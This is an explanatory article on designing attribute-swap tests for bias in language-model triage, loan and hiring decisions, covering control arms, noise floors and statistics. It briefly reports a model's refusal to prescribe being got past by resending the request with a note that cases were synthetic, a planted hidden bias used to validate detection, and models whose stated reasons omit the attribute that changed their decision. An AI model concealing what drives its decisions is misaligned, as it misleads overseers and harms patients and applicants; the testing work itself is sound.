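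Köprü and colleagues' own results also don't consistently support their claim that larger models leak less sentiment. On the hand-made samples, the Llama base models' scores did not fall as model size increased (73%, 75% and 74%).

If each Gemma model judged its own stories, as in most of Holtzman and West's tests, the rise in scores could partly reflect larger models being better at spotting clues, as well as being more likely to leave them. Holtzman and West found no detectable leakage in Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, so size alone does not determine the score.

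The measurements of entrainment show that two kinds of context can have opposite trends in the same models. Kukreja and colleagues fitted the logit rise E to the number of parameters N with a power law:

E(N) = a × N^b

For Cerebras-GPT, b was 0.22 with a random token and −0.33 with a false statement. Doubling model size therefore increased the effect of a random token by about 16% and reduced the effect of a false statement by about 20%. Kukreja and colleagues suggest that larger models are better both at copying from the context and at rejecting what conflicts with their knowledge. A random token doesn't conflict with that knowledge, so only the improvement in copying would change its effect. They did not examine the models' internals to test this explanation.

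Liu and Chu found that in newer models, entrainment fell as model size increased for true statements, as it had for related statements in the older models, but rose slightly for false statements.

Liu and Chu's most useful result for leakage is that an opinion in the context also made other opinion statements more likely, even though they were not in the prompt. For statements that neither appeared in the prompt nor answered the question, the score rose from roughly 0.4–0.6 in the smallest models to 0.8–1.0 in the largest, in all four families they compared. They conclude that small models rely more on repeating tokens and large ones more on similarity of topic or style. GPT-5.4 wrote all the opinion statements, so shared style may account for some of the effect.

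If the same holds for leakage, a larger model would repeat "yellow" less often and write "school bus driver" more often. The measured trend would then depend on how much the prompts and the metric favour repetition. This can't be the whole explanation, because Smilga's 3B model repeated the concept more than the two smaller models. A better comparison would score repeated words and associated words separately, using the same prompts at every model size. Until then, a hospital or bank that moves to a larger model has no good reason to expect less leakage.

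## Designing an attribute-swap test

Neither a model's size nor instruction tuning reliably predicts how much it leaks, so a hospital has to test the model it plans to use. When the output is a decision, such as a triage level, the tester can use an attribute swap, which means running the same note twice with one irrelevant attribute changed and comparing the decisions.

### The invariance condition

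Let f(x) be the model's decision on input x, and let s(x) be the same input with only the irrelevant attribute changed. The decision is invariant under the swap if

f(s(x)) = f(x)

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, require this for every valid swap of a feature that is irrelevant to the decision. Nobody can run every swap, so they take N inputs and compute the flip rate, the share of swapped pairs in which the decision changes:

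flip rate = (number of inputs where f(s(x)) ≠ f(x)) / N

Because of sampling, strict equality is too much to ask of most models. A more reasonable requirement is that the swap leaves the probability of each decision unchanged. If p(x) is the probability that the model marks the patient urgent, then

net effect = p(s(x)) − p(x)

and invariance means a net effect of zero.

The flip rate and the net effect can differ widely. Suppose a swap changes the decision on 12 of 100 notes. The flip rate is 12% regardless of direction. If all 12 patients went from urgent to standard, the estimated average net effect is −12 percentage points, but if 6 went each way, it is zero.

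### From résumés to language models

Swap tests are older than language models. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with about 5,000 invented résumés. They randomly gave each résumé a name common among either white or Black Americans. Employers called back about 9.7% of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6.5% of those with Black-sounding names. An employer would have noticed the same résumé under two names, so the researchers compared averages across different résumés. A model that starts each run with an empty context has no memory of the previous run, so a tester can give it the same text twice and change only the name.

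*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner et al., 2017) defined the idea mathematically. As summarised in *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026), a decision is fair to a person if it would be the same if that person belonged to a different demographic group. The definition relies on a causal model, so changing someone's sex also changes anything it caused, such as the jobs they have held, whereas an attribute swap changes only the words in the input.

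*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro et al., 2020) adapts checks from software testing to language models. In an invariance test, for example, replacing Chicago with Dallas in a tweet that thanks an airline should not change whether a model classifies the tweet as positive. The paper also describes directional tests, in which a change to the input should move the output in a known direction.

### A test for a chest-pain note

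Suppose a hospital wants to know whether the name of a patient's daughter affects his triage level. The following invented note is based on the template that Young and Matthews used:

- Patient: 58-year-old man
- Brought in by: daughter, Ann
- Complaint: chest pain since this morning
- Vital signs: heart rate 92, blood pressure 138/84, breathing rate 18, oxygen saturation 97%, temperature 98.4°F
- History: high blood pressure
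- Medications: lisinopril

The tester first chooses which output to measure. Many American emergency departments triage patients with the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent). Young and Matthews count any change of level as a flip. In *Instability Floors* (2026), Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues count only changes that cross the line between levels 2 and 3. Their measure misses a move from 3 to 4, but for chest pain the line between 2 and 3 probably matters most.

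Next, the tester lists the attributes in the note, and a doctor marks which of them may legitimately affect the level and in which direction. The doctor's answers might look like this:

| Attribute | Legitimate effect on the level | Change that counts as a possible fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Daughter's name | None | Any |
| Insurance | None | Any |
| Limited English | More urgent, if the history is uncertain | Less urgent |
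| Age | More urgent for an older patient | Less urgent for an older patient, or a larger rise than the doctor allows |
| Sex | Small, depending on age | Any change beyond the doctor's limit |

Bellibatlu and colleagues exempt changes in at most one direction for each attribute and task, because exempting both would hide the disparities the test should find. For patients with limited English, they accept earlier follow-up and more referrals, but not later follow-up or fewer referrals. They allow no exemption for insurance in the triage level or in pain relief. They also allow none for age, because hospitals are known to underrate the urgency of older patients and to treat some too aggressively at the end of life. This is strict for chest pain, where age is medically relevant. They chose these directions themselves and no clinician has confirmed them, so a hospital should not simply copy the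 list.

The swap replaces "Ann" with "Joy". Both names have three letters and occupy the same place in the note. An earlier version of Bellibatlu and colleagues' test lacked this kind of fixed slot. It added "with limited English proficiency" to some patients' descriptions and nothing to the others, so the notes differed in length as well as in the patient's English proficiency. In the corrected version, every note has either "full English" or "limited English". An exact match in length isn't always possible ("Native American" is longer than "Black"), so they also report word and character counts.

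Everything except the swapped attribute has to stay the same, including the model version, the temperature, the system prompt and the company that runs the model. If the system orders medical tests, the same test should return the same result in both versions. Young and Matthews ran their main test of Gemini 3 Flash through one service and some follow-up swaps through another. Changing only the gender altered the level in 19.2% of pairs, but changing the name and gender together altered it in 11.7%. The difference could be a real property of the model, but the change of service might also explain it.

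The test needs more than one note, and the choice of notes affects what it can detect. A patient with chest pain and dangerously low blood pressure will be urgent whatever his daughter is called, so the set should include borderline cases, where a small influence could change the level.

Before running anything, the tester should pre-register the outcome, the swap, the number of notes, the planned analysis and how to handle replies that contain no readable level. Otherwise it is tempting to look through many outcomes afterwards and report the one that changed. Young and Matthews fixed four hypotheses in advance but revised one after a pilot with two models, before testing the other three models. They disclosed the change, so readers can give that hypothesis less weight.

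### Control arms

If "Joy" changes the level, the name's cheerful meaning is only one possible reason. Control arms are extra comparisons that test the other explanations.

| Control arm | Change to the note | Explanation it tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identical re-run | None | The decision varies even on the same input |
| Sham attribute | "Ann" becomes "Amy" | Any change of name affects the decision |
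| Rare token | "Ann" becomes "Zav", an invented name | An unfamiliar word affects the decision |
| Paraphrase | "Brought in by" becomes "Driven in by" | Any small change of wording affects the decision |

Bellibatlu and colleagues used the first three arms, with eye colour as the sham attribute and an invented nationality as the rare token. They treat a difference as credible only to the extent that it exceeds the largest difference from those three arms. So if "Joy" changed the urgency level on 9 of 100 notes and "Amy" on 8, the hospital would have little reason to blame the meaning of "Joy". The tester should also compare the directions of the changes, because nine that all lower the urgency are more suspicious than eight that go both ways. "Sue" would be a poor control name in a hospital note because the word also means taking someone to court.

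A pilot by Bellibatlu and colleagues shows why the identical re-run is necessary. They used four synthetic cases with six outcomes each. Changing the description from the reference patient to a Black woman on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes, altered 6 of the 24 outcomes. Running the reference description again altered 5, so the 6 changes can't be taken as evidence that the new description had an effect. The sham attribute altered 2 outcomes and the invented nationality 1.

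The pilot was too small to show whether the patient's description had an effect, and its prescribing requests were worded inconsistently. The model declined the first request to prescribe for the reference patient, so the researchers sent it again with an added explanation that the cases were synthetic. The comparison patients' requests lacked this explanation, so for the two of six outcomes that came from the prescribing step, the notes differed in more than the description. A tester who has to repeat a request should therefore keep its exact wording or rerun every arm with the new wording.

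For the paraphrase arm, the closest example is a set of 300 control pairs by Basu and Chakraborty that differed only in punctuation or one synonym, such as "significant" and "substantial". About 5% of the decisions changed. They also propose replacing random words of equal length in the same part of the text, 20 times per case, and require the real swap to have a larger effect than the average random one in more than 55% of cases. This is a good control, but the threshold is too high for their formula. The real swap can have a larger effect only if it changes the decision, so the share of such cases cannot exceed the flip rate, and the highest flip rate they report for any domain and type of swap is 22.6%. Comparing the average flip rates of the real and random swaps would avoid the problem.

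### A change that should alter the decision

A model that puts every patient at level 2 would pass every swap test, so the tester also needs a change that should alter the decision. In the chest-pain note, oxygen saturation could fall from 97% to 84%. The doctor should confirm in advance that this drop calls for a more urgent level. If the model's output doesn't change in response, its result on the swap of the daughter's name should not count as a pass.

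Young and Matthews encountered a model that gave nearly constant answers. When they asked Gemini 3 Flash to reason step by step, it put 93% of patients at level 1. Its agreement with the levels hospital staff had assigned fell from 0.598 to 0.006, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. But its flip rate for the combined name and gender swap barely changed, from 11.7% to 11.6%, so the flip rate alone would not have revealed that the model had become useless for triage.

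The test also has to be able to detect a real bias. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) checked their own method in *Biases in the Blind Spot* by using the system prompt to make Gemma 3 27B favour or disfavour each of 20 attributes without mentioning them in its reasoning. The method found 34 of these 40 hidden biases and got the direction right each time. A hospital could similarly check its swap test by secretly instructing a copy of its system to lower the urgency of patients whose daughter is called Joy. If the test missed this planted bias, finding no bias in the real system would be weak evidence that it has none.

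Bellibatlu and colleagues suggest a different check, which seems weaker. Doctors have often given Black patients less pain relief than white patients, so the researchers would consider their test invalid for this purpose if it didn't find the same pattern in a model. But the model might not have that bias. A planted bias avoids this ambiguity because the tester knows it exists.

### When the swap itself is broken

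A swap can change more than the tester intended. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) used a program to replace the correct answer in a passage with another name, date or number, to test whether small models would notice that the passage was misleading. Of the 200 altered passages Setiawan read, 118 read naturally, 56 were slightly awkward or kept a clue to the original answer, and 26 were broken. One broken passage replaced the Dutch Empire with a brewery, and so described a conflict "between the Republic of Indonesia and Samuel Adams Brewery". Swaps of organisation names failed most often, at 41%, because the program treated companies, sports teams and political bodies as interchangeable. Swaps of people's names and place names failed 9% to 10% of the time.

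One person judged all 200 passages, so another reader might judge some of them differently. The broken swaps made little difference in this study, where the models answered wrongly 33.0% of the time on all the misleading passages and 34.1% on the audited ones that were not broken. Broken swaps could distort the result more in a test for bias, where the real effect may be only a few percentage points. If 13% of the swaps were broken and half of those changed the decision, they would add 6.5 points to the flip rate.

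Some cases can't be swapped. Young and Matthews left 22 cases out of their gender comparison because the complaint concerned, for example, pregnancy or the prostate. In other cases, the swap has to be carried through the whole text. If "man" is changed to "woman" but the note later mentions "his wife", it is no longer the same case with one attribute changed.

A language model can check swaps in bulk, but people should still read a sample. Arcuschin and colleagues had a model rate the altered texts for changes beyond the intended attribute, and this check removed 42% of the attributes they had planned to test. The model's ratings were within one point of human ratings 80% of the time. Some odd combinations still passed, such as a loan applicant called Miguel Garcia with a Hindu affiliation. Such a person could exist, but the unusual combination might affect the decision as much as the religion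 does.

### What a name carries

Names are a convenient attribute to swap because they are short and appear in most files, but they carry several signals. Mohammed suggests a religion and perhaps a nationality. In the United States, Ethel suggests an old woman and Kayla a younger one. Changing James Smith to Jamal Washington is meant to signal race, but readers may also associate the names with different social classes, and a language model may have learned the same associations. If the model's decision changes, the swap alone doesn't show which signal caused it.

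Young and Matthews separated some of these signals by changing the name and the gender one at a time. The table gives their results for DeepSeek V3.1. The last column is the ratio of flips in which the female version was less urgent to flips in which the male version was, so 1 means the two were equally common.

| Swap | Example | Pairs with a changed level | Tilt against the female version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
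| Name and gender | Keisha, female, becomes a man with a man's name | 12.0% | 2.15 |
| Gender only | Keisha, female, becomes Keisha, male | 11.0% | 1.57 |
| Name only | Keisha, female, becomes Aaliyah, female | 9.9% | Not applicable |

Changing only the stated gender tilted the decisions against women. The tilt was stronger when the name changed too, perhaps because the name added a second signal of gender. Or an unusual combination like "Keisha, male" may have weakened the effect when only the gender changed.

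The name-only swap doesn't measure the gender signal in the name because it replaced one woman's name with another. To measure that signal, a tester would have to replace Keisha with a man's name and either keep the stated gender as female or omit it. The 9.9% is also hard to interpret because Young and Matthews didn't run identical inputs twice on DeepSeek. Some of the changed decisions may come from the instability floor, the rate at which the decision changes when the same input is run again.

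Even the names Keisha and Aaliyah have different associations. Aaliyah is of Arabic origin and became popular in the United States only in the 1990s, so it is a surprising name for a 59-year-old American. Using many names for each group makes it less likely that one name's peculiarities determine the result, but it doesn't remove a signal that most of the names share, such as class. To test religion on its own, a tester can keep the name and state the religion in a separate slot, as Arcuschin and colleagues did with the loan applications. But an explicit statement is more noticeable than a name, and a model may respond to it differently.

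### Can sex change while all else stays fixed?

Some philosophers reject the comparison these tests seem to rest on. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* that it makes no sense to change a person's sex and keep everything else about them the same. They mainly criticize causal diagrams, in which arrows show what affects what.

Graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s are a well-known example. The university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but the gap disappeared within departments, because women applied more often to departments that were harder to get into. The usual diagram has one arrow from sex to admission and another path from sex to admission through the choice of department. To isolate the direct effect, an analyst imagines fixing the department and changing only the applicant's sex.

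This step assumes modularity, which means that each arrow stands for a separate mechanism that one can change without disturbing the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that many supposed social consequences of sex are part of what it means to be a woman or a man in a society, so sex isn't a self-contained trait like having size 8 feet. If they are right, an analyst who holds those consequences fixed is no longer studying sex as it exists. They believe most interpretations of résumé experiments make the same mistake. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) raise related doubts in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*.

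The objection matters in practice for triage. Suppose a woman's note says that she came in twice last year and went home with a diagnosis of anxiety. Young and Matthews cite a review finding that women's reports of pain are more often attributed to psychological causes than men's. She may therefore have received the earlier diagnosis partly because she is a woman. If the tester changes "woman" to "man" and leaves the history unchanged, the note will describe a man whose record reflects how doctors treat women.

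Bellibatlu and colleagues avoid the objection by claiming only that swapping a description tests invariance to the string of words, not a causal counterfactual about the person. If two sets of notes differ only in that one has "woman" and the other "man", and the levels differ by more than chance, then the word affected the levels, regardless of what sex is.

The reply is sound, but it limits what the tester can conclude. The hospital can report that the word "woman" lowered the urgency of these notes by a certain amount, but not that this is the effect of being a woman. A net effect of zero also wouldn't show that the model treats women fairly. The model might give the old anxiety diagnosis too much weight, and swapping "woman" for "man" can't reveal this because both versions contain the diagnosis. The tester would need a second swap that removes the diagnosis.

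### Comparing free text

A triage system may also write a note about the patient, and two notes are harder to compare than two levels. A program can count words and check for specific content, such as whether the note recommends a heart tracing. Judging tone usually requires human readers. They should not know which version of the input produced which note, because someone who expects "Joy" to make a note more cheerful may read it as cheerful even when it isn't.

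To keep the rating blind, the tester can remove the daughter's name from both notes, put them in random order and ask two people to rate how urgent each note makes the case sound, from 1 to 5. The raters also say whether each note casts doubt on the patient's account, for example with wording such as he "claims" to be in pain. The tester should include some pairs generated from identical inputs to show how much the ratings differ when the name hasn't changed.

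As a broader check, the tester can use Holtzman and West's forced-choice test, in which a reader guesses which of the two notes came from the input with "Joy". The test may reveal a harmless trace of the name, so the tester still needs the ratings to find out what changed.

Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that paired swaps can work with any relevant measurement of a text, such as a quality score or a count of certain mentions. This is plausible, but their three main tasks all used yes-or-no decisions.

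### Searching for attributes nobody listed

Testers can list only the attributes they think of. They might look for others in the model's explanations, but these can leave out an attribute that affected the decision. In one pair of loan applications from Arcuschin and colleagues, only a sentence about the applicant's religion differed. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, citing the debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other, saying that good credit outweighed the same ratio. It didn't cite religion as a reason in either answer.

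Arcuschin and colleagues automated the search for such attributes:

1. A program sorts the inputs into 10 groups by similarity and picks 3 from each.
2. A language model reads these 30 inputs, but not the tested model's answers, and proposes attributes that might affect the decision.
3. For each attribute, it writes instructions for adding it to an input and for removing it. Another check discards attributes whose swaps change too much else.
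4. The program drops attributes that the tested model cites as a reason in more than 30% of its ordinary answers.
5. It runs swapped pairs for the remaining attributes, starting with 20 inputs per group and doubling the number at each stage. It stops early when the evidence is very strong or an effect looks unlikely to emerge.
6. It reports the attributes with a statistically significant effect that the model cites in at most 30% of the discordant pairs, those whose two decisions differ.

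Testing many attributes produces false alarms. With 100 irrelevant attributes and the usual 5% threshold, about five would look significant by chance. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore divide the threshold by the number of attributes tested, which makes false alarms rare but hides some small effects.

The search covered seven models making hiring, loan and university admission decisions. It found gender and race, which earlier researchers had tested by hand, and some attributes they had not tested. QwQ-32B was 4 percentage points more likely to invite applicants whose résumés showed Spanish ability, although the job description didn't mention languages. Two Gemma models approved more loans when the application had a formal tone.

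The search can still miss attributes that the proposing model doesn't suggest, and its results vary between runs. In five runs on loan decisions with one model, it found a gender effect every time and an effect of English proficiency four times. Its fourth and sixth steps discard influences that the model cites, because Arcuschin and colleagues wanted only unstated ones. A hospital should keep the cited influences too, because a triage level that depends on insurance is a fault even if insurance appears in the model's stated reasons.

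Some of the attributes that the search finds may be relevant. A formal tone, for example, might reflect how carefully an applicant prepared the form, although a bank may have good reasons not to reward it. The domain expert should therefore mark the new attributes in the same way as the original ones.

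## Telling an attribute's effect from chance

A language model may change its decision even when its input stays the same. A tester who replaces "Ann" with "Joy" therefore has to know how often this happens (the instability floor) before attributing a changed decision to the name.

### How unstable decisions are

Bellibatlu and colleagues measured this floor with 16 vignettes (short invented cases). They ran the identical text of each vignette ten times, and in each run a model made six yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to admit the patient. Ten runs form 45 pairs, so comparing each pair on every decision gave 16 × 6 × 45 = 4,320 comparisons for their main model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The two decisions differed in 374 of these comparisons, a floor of 8.7%.

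The floor was 2.2% for whether to move the patient to intensive care and 17.9% for whether a controlled drug called for caution. The prompt gave no criteria for caution, so part of the 17.9% may come from the vague question.

Five other models answered the same vignettes. The table gives the floors as percentages, for all six decisions together and for whether the patient belongs in triage level 1 or 2.

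| Model | All six decisions | Triage level 1 or 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.7 | 7.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.5 | 43.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 9.5 | 26.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Phi-3 mini (3.8B) | 23.7 | 31.0 |

Llama's triage decisions on these vignettes were not much more repeatable than coin tosses, two of which differ half the time. Qwen3 4B has the lowest floor and Phi-3 mini the highest, although they are almost the same size, so a hospital can't estimate its model's floor from that of another model of similar size.

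A swap test's noise floor, the rate at which answers change when the same note is rerun, has to be measured on the notes used in that test. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same answer in all ten runs for 75 of the 96 combinations of vignette and decision, so the whole floor came from the other 21. A set with more borderline notes, which a swap test needs, will usually have a higher floor. An earlier attempt with only four vignettes put the floor at 13.6%.

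### Reducing the floor

Running each note several times and taking the majority decision makes the result more stable. With five runs per decision, the floor for Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 8.7% to 5.3%, a reduction of 39% (95% confidence interval 18% to 64%). Voting helps little when a decision is close to an even split, because the majority can easily go either way.

Voting also changes the system under test. Suppose a swap raises the probability of "urgent" in a single run from 30% to 40%. With a majority vote over five runs, the probability rises from about 16% to 32%, so voting makes the effect larger. If the swap raises the single-run probability from 10% to 20%, voting makes the effect smaller, with a rise from about 1% to 6%. A hospital that runs its model once per patient should therefore test single runs.

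Setting the temperature to 0 removes the random draw, but a model's answers to the same prompt can still vary. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran four models on their own computer at temperature 0 and found no disagreement between repeated answers in three of them, but a rate of 2.7% in the fourth, Phi-3 mini. Another model, gpt-oss-20b, ran on a commercial service, and its answers differed in 22 of 960 comparisons. Such services process many users' requests in batches, and the make-up of a batch can affect how the computer rounds its calculations. The rounding slightly changes the logits, which is enough to change the answer when two tokens are nearly tied.

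*Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) measured this effect in a much larger test of models that return a choice or a score instead of text, mostly at temperature 0. Re-running the models with reshuffled batches changed 0.52% of 1.19 million decisions, and up to 4.2% of the smallest untuned model's choices. These rates are low, but a name's real effect may also be only a percentage point or two.

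If the hospital's system samples at a higher temperature, a test at temperature 0 doesn't show how the system behaves, because temperature 0 can exaggerate or hide a shift in the probabilities.

A tester can also give both versions of a note the same seed, a number that fixes the random draws. Young and Matthews (2026) did this in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* to reduce chance differences. But their floor came from pairs with different seeds, which would make the same-seed flip rate look low in comparison, so they also computed flip rates using different seeds. One of their providers didn't accept a seed and another ignored it, so a tester should check that the setting works.

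### An effect adds only its square

Subtracting the floor from the flip rate doesn't necessarily give the effect of the name. For a yes-or-no decision, let p be the probability that the model marks the original note urgent, and q the probability for the swapped note. The net effect of the name is q − p.

If the tester runs the original note twice, the decisions differ when one run says urgent and the other doesn't:

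floor of the original = p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

The floor of the swapped note is 2q(1 − q) for the same reason. If the tester runs each version once, the decisions differ with probability

expected flip rate = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q

Multiplying out and rearranging gives the identity that Bellibatlu and colleagues derive:

expected flip rate = average of the two floors + (q − p)²

When the swap has no effect, the expected flip rate equals the floor. A real effect raises it above the floor by only the square of the effect's size.

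| p (original) | q (swapped) | Floor of the original | Floor of the swapped note | Expected flip rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.58 |

If changing the name raises the probability of "urgent" from 0.3 to 0.4, ten more patients in every hundred get urgent care. But the average floor, the flip rate expected from chance alone, is 0.45, and the name's effect adds only 0.01 to it. In a test with 1,000 notes and a flip rate near 10%, the standard error is also about 0.01, so the excess would be hard to distinguish from chance even if the tester knew both floors exactly.

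The rise from 0.6 to 0.7 is just as large, but the expected flip rate of 0.46 is below the original note's floor of 0.48. This is because the swapped note's probability is further from one half, so its result varies less between runs. A tester who re-ran only the original notes would see fewer changes from the swap than from the re-run, and might conclude that the name has no effect. A flip rate at or below the floor is therefore not evidence of fairness.

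Basu and Chakraborty make this mistake when they infer that protections against demographic bias are "broadly effective" because flip rates for swaps of names and other demographic details stayed below a noise baseline of about 5% in all ten areas they tested. By the identity, rates this low are compatible with a real effect. Their results also suggest that 5% is the wrong baseline, since it came from separate pairs with small changes of wording. Demographic swaps had an average flip rate of 2.2%, and a swap's expected flip rate can't be lower than the average of the two floors, so the true floor for those vignettes was probably below 5%.

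They also tried to separate bias from noise by comparing the model's stated reasons before and after the swap. When the decision flipped, they called the flip spurious if the two explanations had the same meaning and reasoned if they didn't. By this rule, 80% of 140 flips were reasoned. However, a model can also give different reasons when it answers the same prompt twice, so a difference in the reasons doesn't show that the swap caused the flip. Making the same comparison on repeated runs of an identical prompt would show how often this happens.

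### Counting the direction of the changes

The better approach is to look at which way the decisions changed. Suppose a hospital runs 1,000 notes once with "Ann" and once with "Joy", and two different models give these results:

| | Urgent with "Ann", standard with "Joy" | Standard with "Ann", urgent with "Joy" | Flip rate | Estimated net effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 42 | 18 | 6% | −2.4 points |
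| Model B | 31 | 29 | 6% | −0.2 points |

Each model has 60 discordant pairs. If the name has no effect on a note, then p = q, and each discordant pair is like the toss of a fair coin, with a change from urgent to standard as likely as the reverse. A split at least as uneven as 42 to 18 would then occur only about 3 times in 1,000, so model A very probably lowers the urgency when the daughter's name is Joy. A split at least as uneven as 31 to 29 would occur about 90% of the time.

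This is McNemar's test, and it has two advantages over comparing the flip rate with the floor. The tester doesn't need to know the floor, because the test uses only the pairs in which the decision changed. The test also responds to the effect itself rather than its square. A decision changes to urgent with probability (1 − p)q and to standard with probability p(1 − q), and the difference is q − p, the net effect.

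With 60 discordant pairs among 1,000 notes, the estimates still have a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points in either direction. The net effect for model B could therefore be a loss of up to about 1.7 points, so the hospital shouldn't report that the name has no effect.

The test can't give a small p-value when there are few discordant pairs. With four, the two-sided p-value is 2/16, or 0.125, even if all four change in the same direction. At least six are needed to get below 0.05. The pilot by Bellibatlu and colleagues had four vignettes, so it could not have produced a significant result for any single decision.

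### Effects that cancel out

McNemar's test measures an overall direction, so it can miss effects that differ between notes. The name Joy might lower the urgency rating for chest pain and raise it for a fall. If the two effects are equally large and common, the discordant pairs will split evenly between the two directions.

Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated this with probabilities based on their main model. In one scenario, the swap raised the probability of a decision by 10 percentage points in every vignette. In another, it raised the probability in half the vignettes and lowered it in the other half. The table shows the percentage of 2,000 simulations in which the test found a significant effect.

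| Number of vignettes | No effect | Same direction in all | Opposite directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 50 | 0.4 | 14.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.3 | 44.2 | 2.1 |
| 300 | 2.9 | 94.4 | 5.2 |

With 300 vignettes, the test almost always detected the consistent effect but almost never the opposing ones. With 100, it usually missed even the consistent effect, so a test with a few dozen notes will probably miss an effect of this size.

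Flip rates don't solve the problem of opposite effects canceling. The squares of these effects don't cancel, but in this simulation they raised the expected flip rate only 0.6 points above the average floor. It helps more to decide in advance which kinds of notes might show different effects, such as those about chest pain and those about falls, and to run the signed test separately for each kind.

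For a single important note, the tester can estimate p and q directly by running both versions many times. When the answers are split almost evenly, estimating the net effect to within 10 percentage points takes about 190 runs of each version.

### When no decision changes

Suppose the swap changes none of 100 decisions. If the true flip rate is r, the probability of seeing no flips is (1 − r)^100. This is 5% when r is about 3%, so the result is still compatible with a true rate of up to roughly 3%. In general, zero flips in n pairs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3/n, or 0.3% with 1,000 pairs.

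A result of zero flips also puts an upper limit on the size of the net effect, because an average net effect of 4 percentage points requires an expected flip rate of at least 4%. Zero flips are therefore much more informative than a flip rate that matches the floor. The limit applies only to notes like those tested, so if they all described clear emergencies, it does not cover borderline patients.

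Pooling results from several models can make a finding of no effect look stronger than it is. In Basu and Chakraborty's tests of loan decisions, demographic swaps changed none of about 110 decisions, and the paper gives an upper limit of 3.4% on the rate of change. But those decisions came from 11 models with about 10 vignettes each. For any one model, zero changes in 10 decisions is compatible with a true rate of up to 26%.

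The probabilities can also change when a test finds no changed answers. The models studied by Mozo Quesada and colleagues usually report a probability for each option as well as their choice. On questions where the text didn't say which of two people was meant, a commercial model called Jev chose "unknown" 99.5% of the time, but the probability it gave to the other answers still leaned towards the stereotype. When a system provides probabilities, the tester should compare them directly, which also avoids sampling noise.

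*Belief-Sim* (2026) notes that a low flip rate also doesn't rule out bias that works through correlated information. The old anxiety diagnosis in the woman's note was an example of such information.

### The smallest effect a test can detect

Whenever a test finds no significant effect, readers need to know how large an effect it could have found. Young and Matthews report this as the minimum detectable difference, the effect that a test would detect 80% of the time:

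minimum detectable difference = 2.80 × s / √n

Here n is the number of independent pairs and s is the standard deviation of the differences within pairs. For a yes-or-no decision, each difference is +1, −1 or 0, and s is close to the square root of the flip rate if the net effect is small. With a flip rate of 6%, s is about 0.245. A test with 1,000 notes could detect a net effect of about 2.2 percentage points, and a test with 100 notes could detect one of about 7 points.

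In the first of their two studies, Young and Matthews could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in how often models recommended strong opioids. They rightly say they detected no difference, without claiming to have proved there is none.

### Few cases and many comparisons

Running the same notes repeatedly doesn't replace having more notes. If a tester runs one note 500 times with each name, the 500 pairs are no more independent than the repeated koala outputs were.

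One solution is to treat each case as the unit of analysis. In the larger of their two studies, Young and Matthews averaged the differences within each case and then applied a sign-flip test to the averages. If the patient's identity has no effect, each case's average is as likely to be positive as negative. A program therefore recalculates the overall average for every combination of signs, or for a large random sample of them, and counts how often the result is at least as far from zero as the observed average.

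Six cases give 2^6 = 64 combinations, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/64, or 0.031. The study compared seven patient identities with a white man, and correcting for seven comparisons required a p-value below about 0.007. No result from those six cases could have met this requirement, however biased the model was, so the study's conclusions depend mainly on its other 50 cases.

Young and Matthews made 1,386 comparisons in that study, so about 69 would be significant at the 5% level even if no patient identity had any effect. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests, as Arcuschin and colleagues did, is a strict correction. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is milder and limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported effects:

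1. Sort the p-values of all K tests from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 5% × k / K.
3. Report the effects with the k smallest p-values.

Basu and Chakraborty planned to correct for multiple comparisons across 330 tests, one for each of 11 models in 30 combinations of area and type of swap. Each test checks for a flip rate above 5%, but with only 10 vignettes it has little chance of detecting one. Without correction, at least 3 of the 10 decisions would have to flip for a significant result. With correction, if only one of the 330 tests showed an effect, that test would need at least 5 flips. Testing fewer combinations with more vignettes in each would have been more informative.

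### Scores instead of decisions

Some systems give a score, such as an urgency from 0 to 100. Scores often change slightly between runs, so a flip rate would count nearly every pair as changed. The usual alternative is a paired effect size:

d_z = average change in the score / standard deviation of the changes

Like the flip rate, d_z needs a noise floor. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, asked 37 models to fill in workplace questionnaires as particular employees, then swapped the employee's gender, role or education. With 100 respondents, re-running identical profiles gave an average absolute d_z of about 0.09. This is close to what chance would produce. The average of 100 random changes has a standard error of one tenth of their standard deviation, so d_z typically falls between −0.1 and 0.1 when the profiles are identical. With 400 respondents, the floor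 would be about half as high.

| Swap | Average d_z, ignoring sign | Average shift, in human standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manager or non-manager | 1.07 | 0.49 |
| Higher or secondary education | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| Woman or man | 0.17 | 0.06 |

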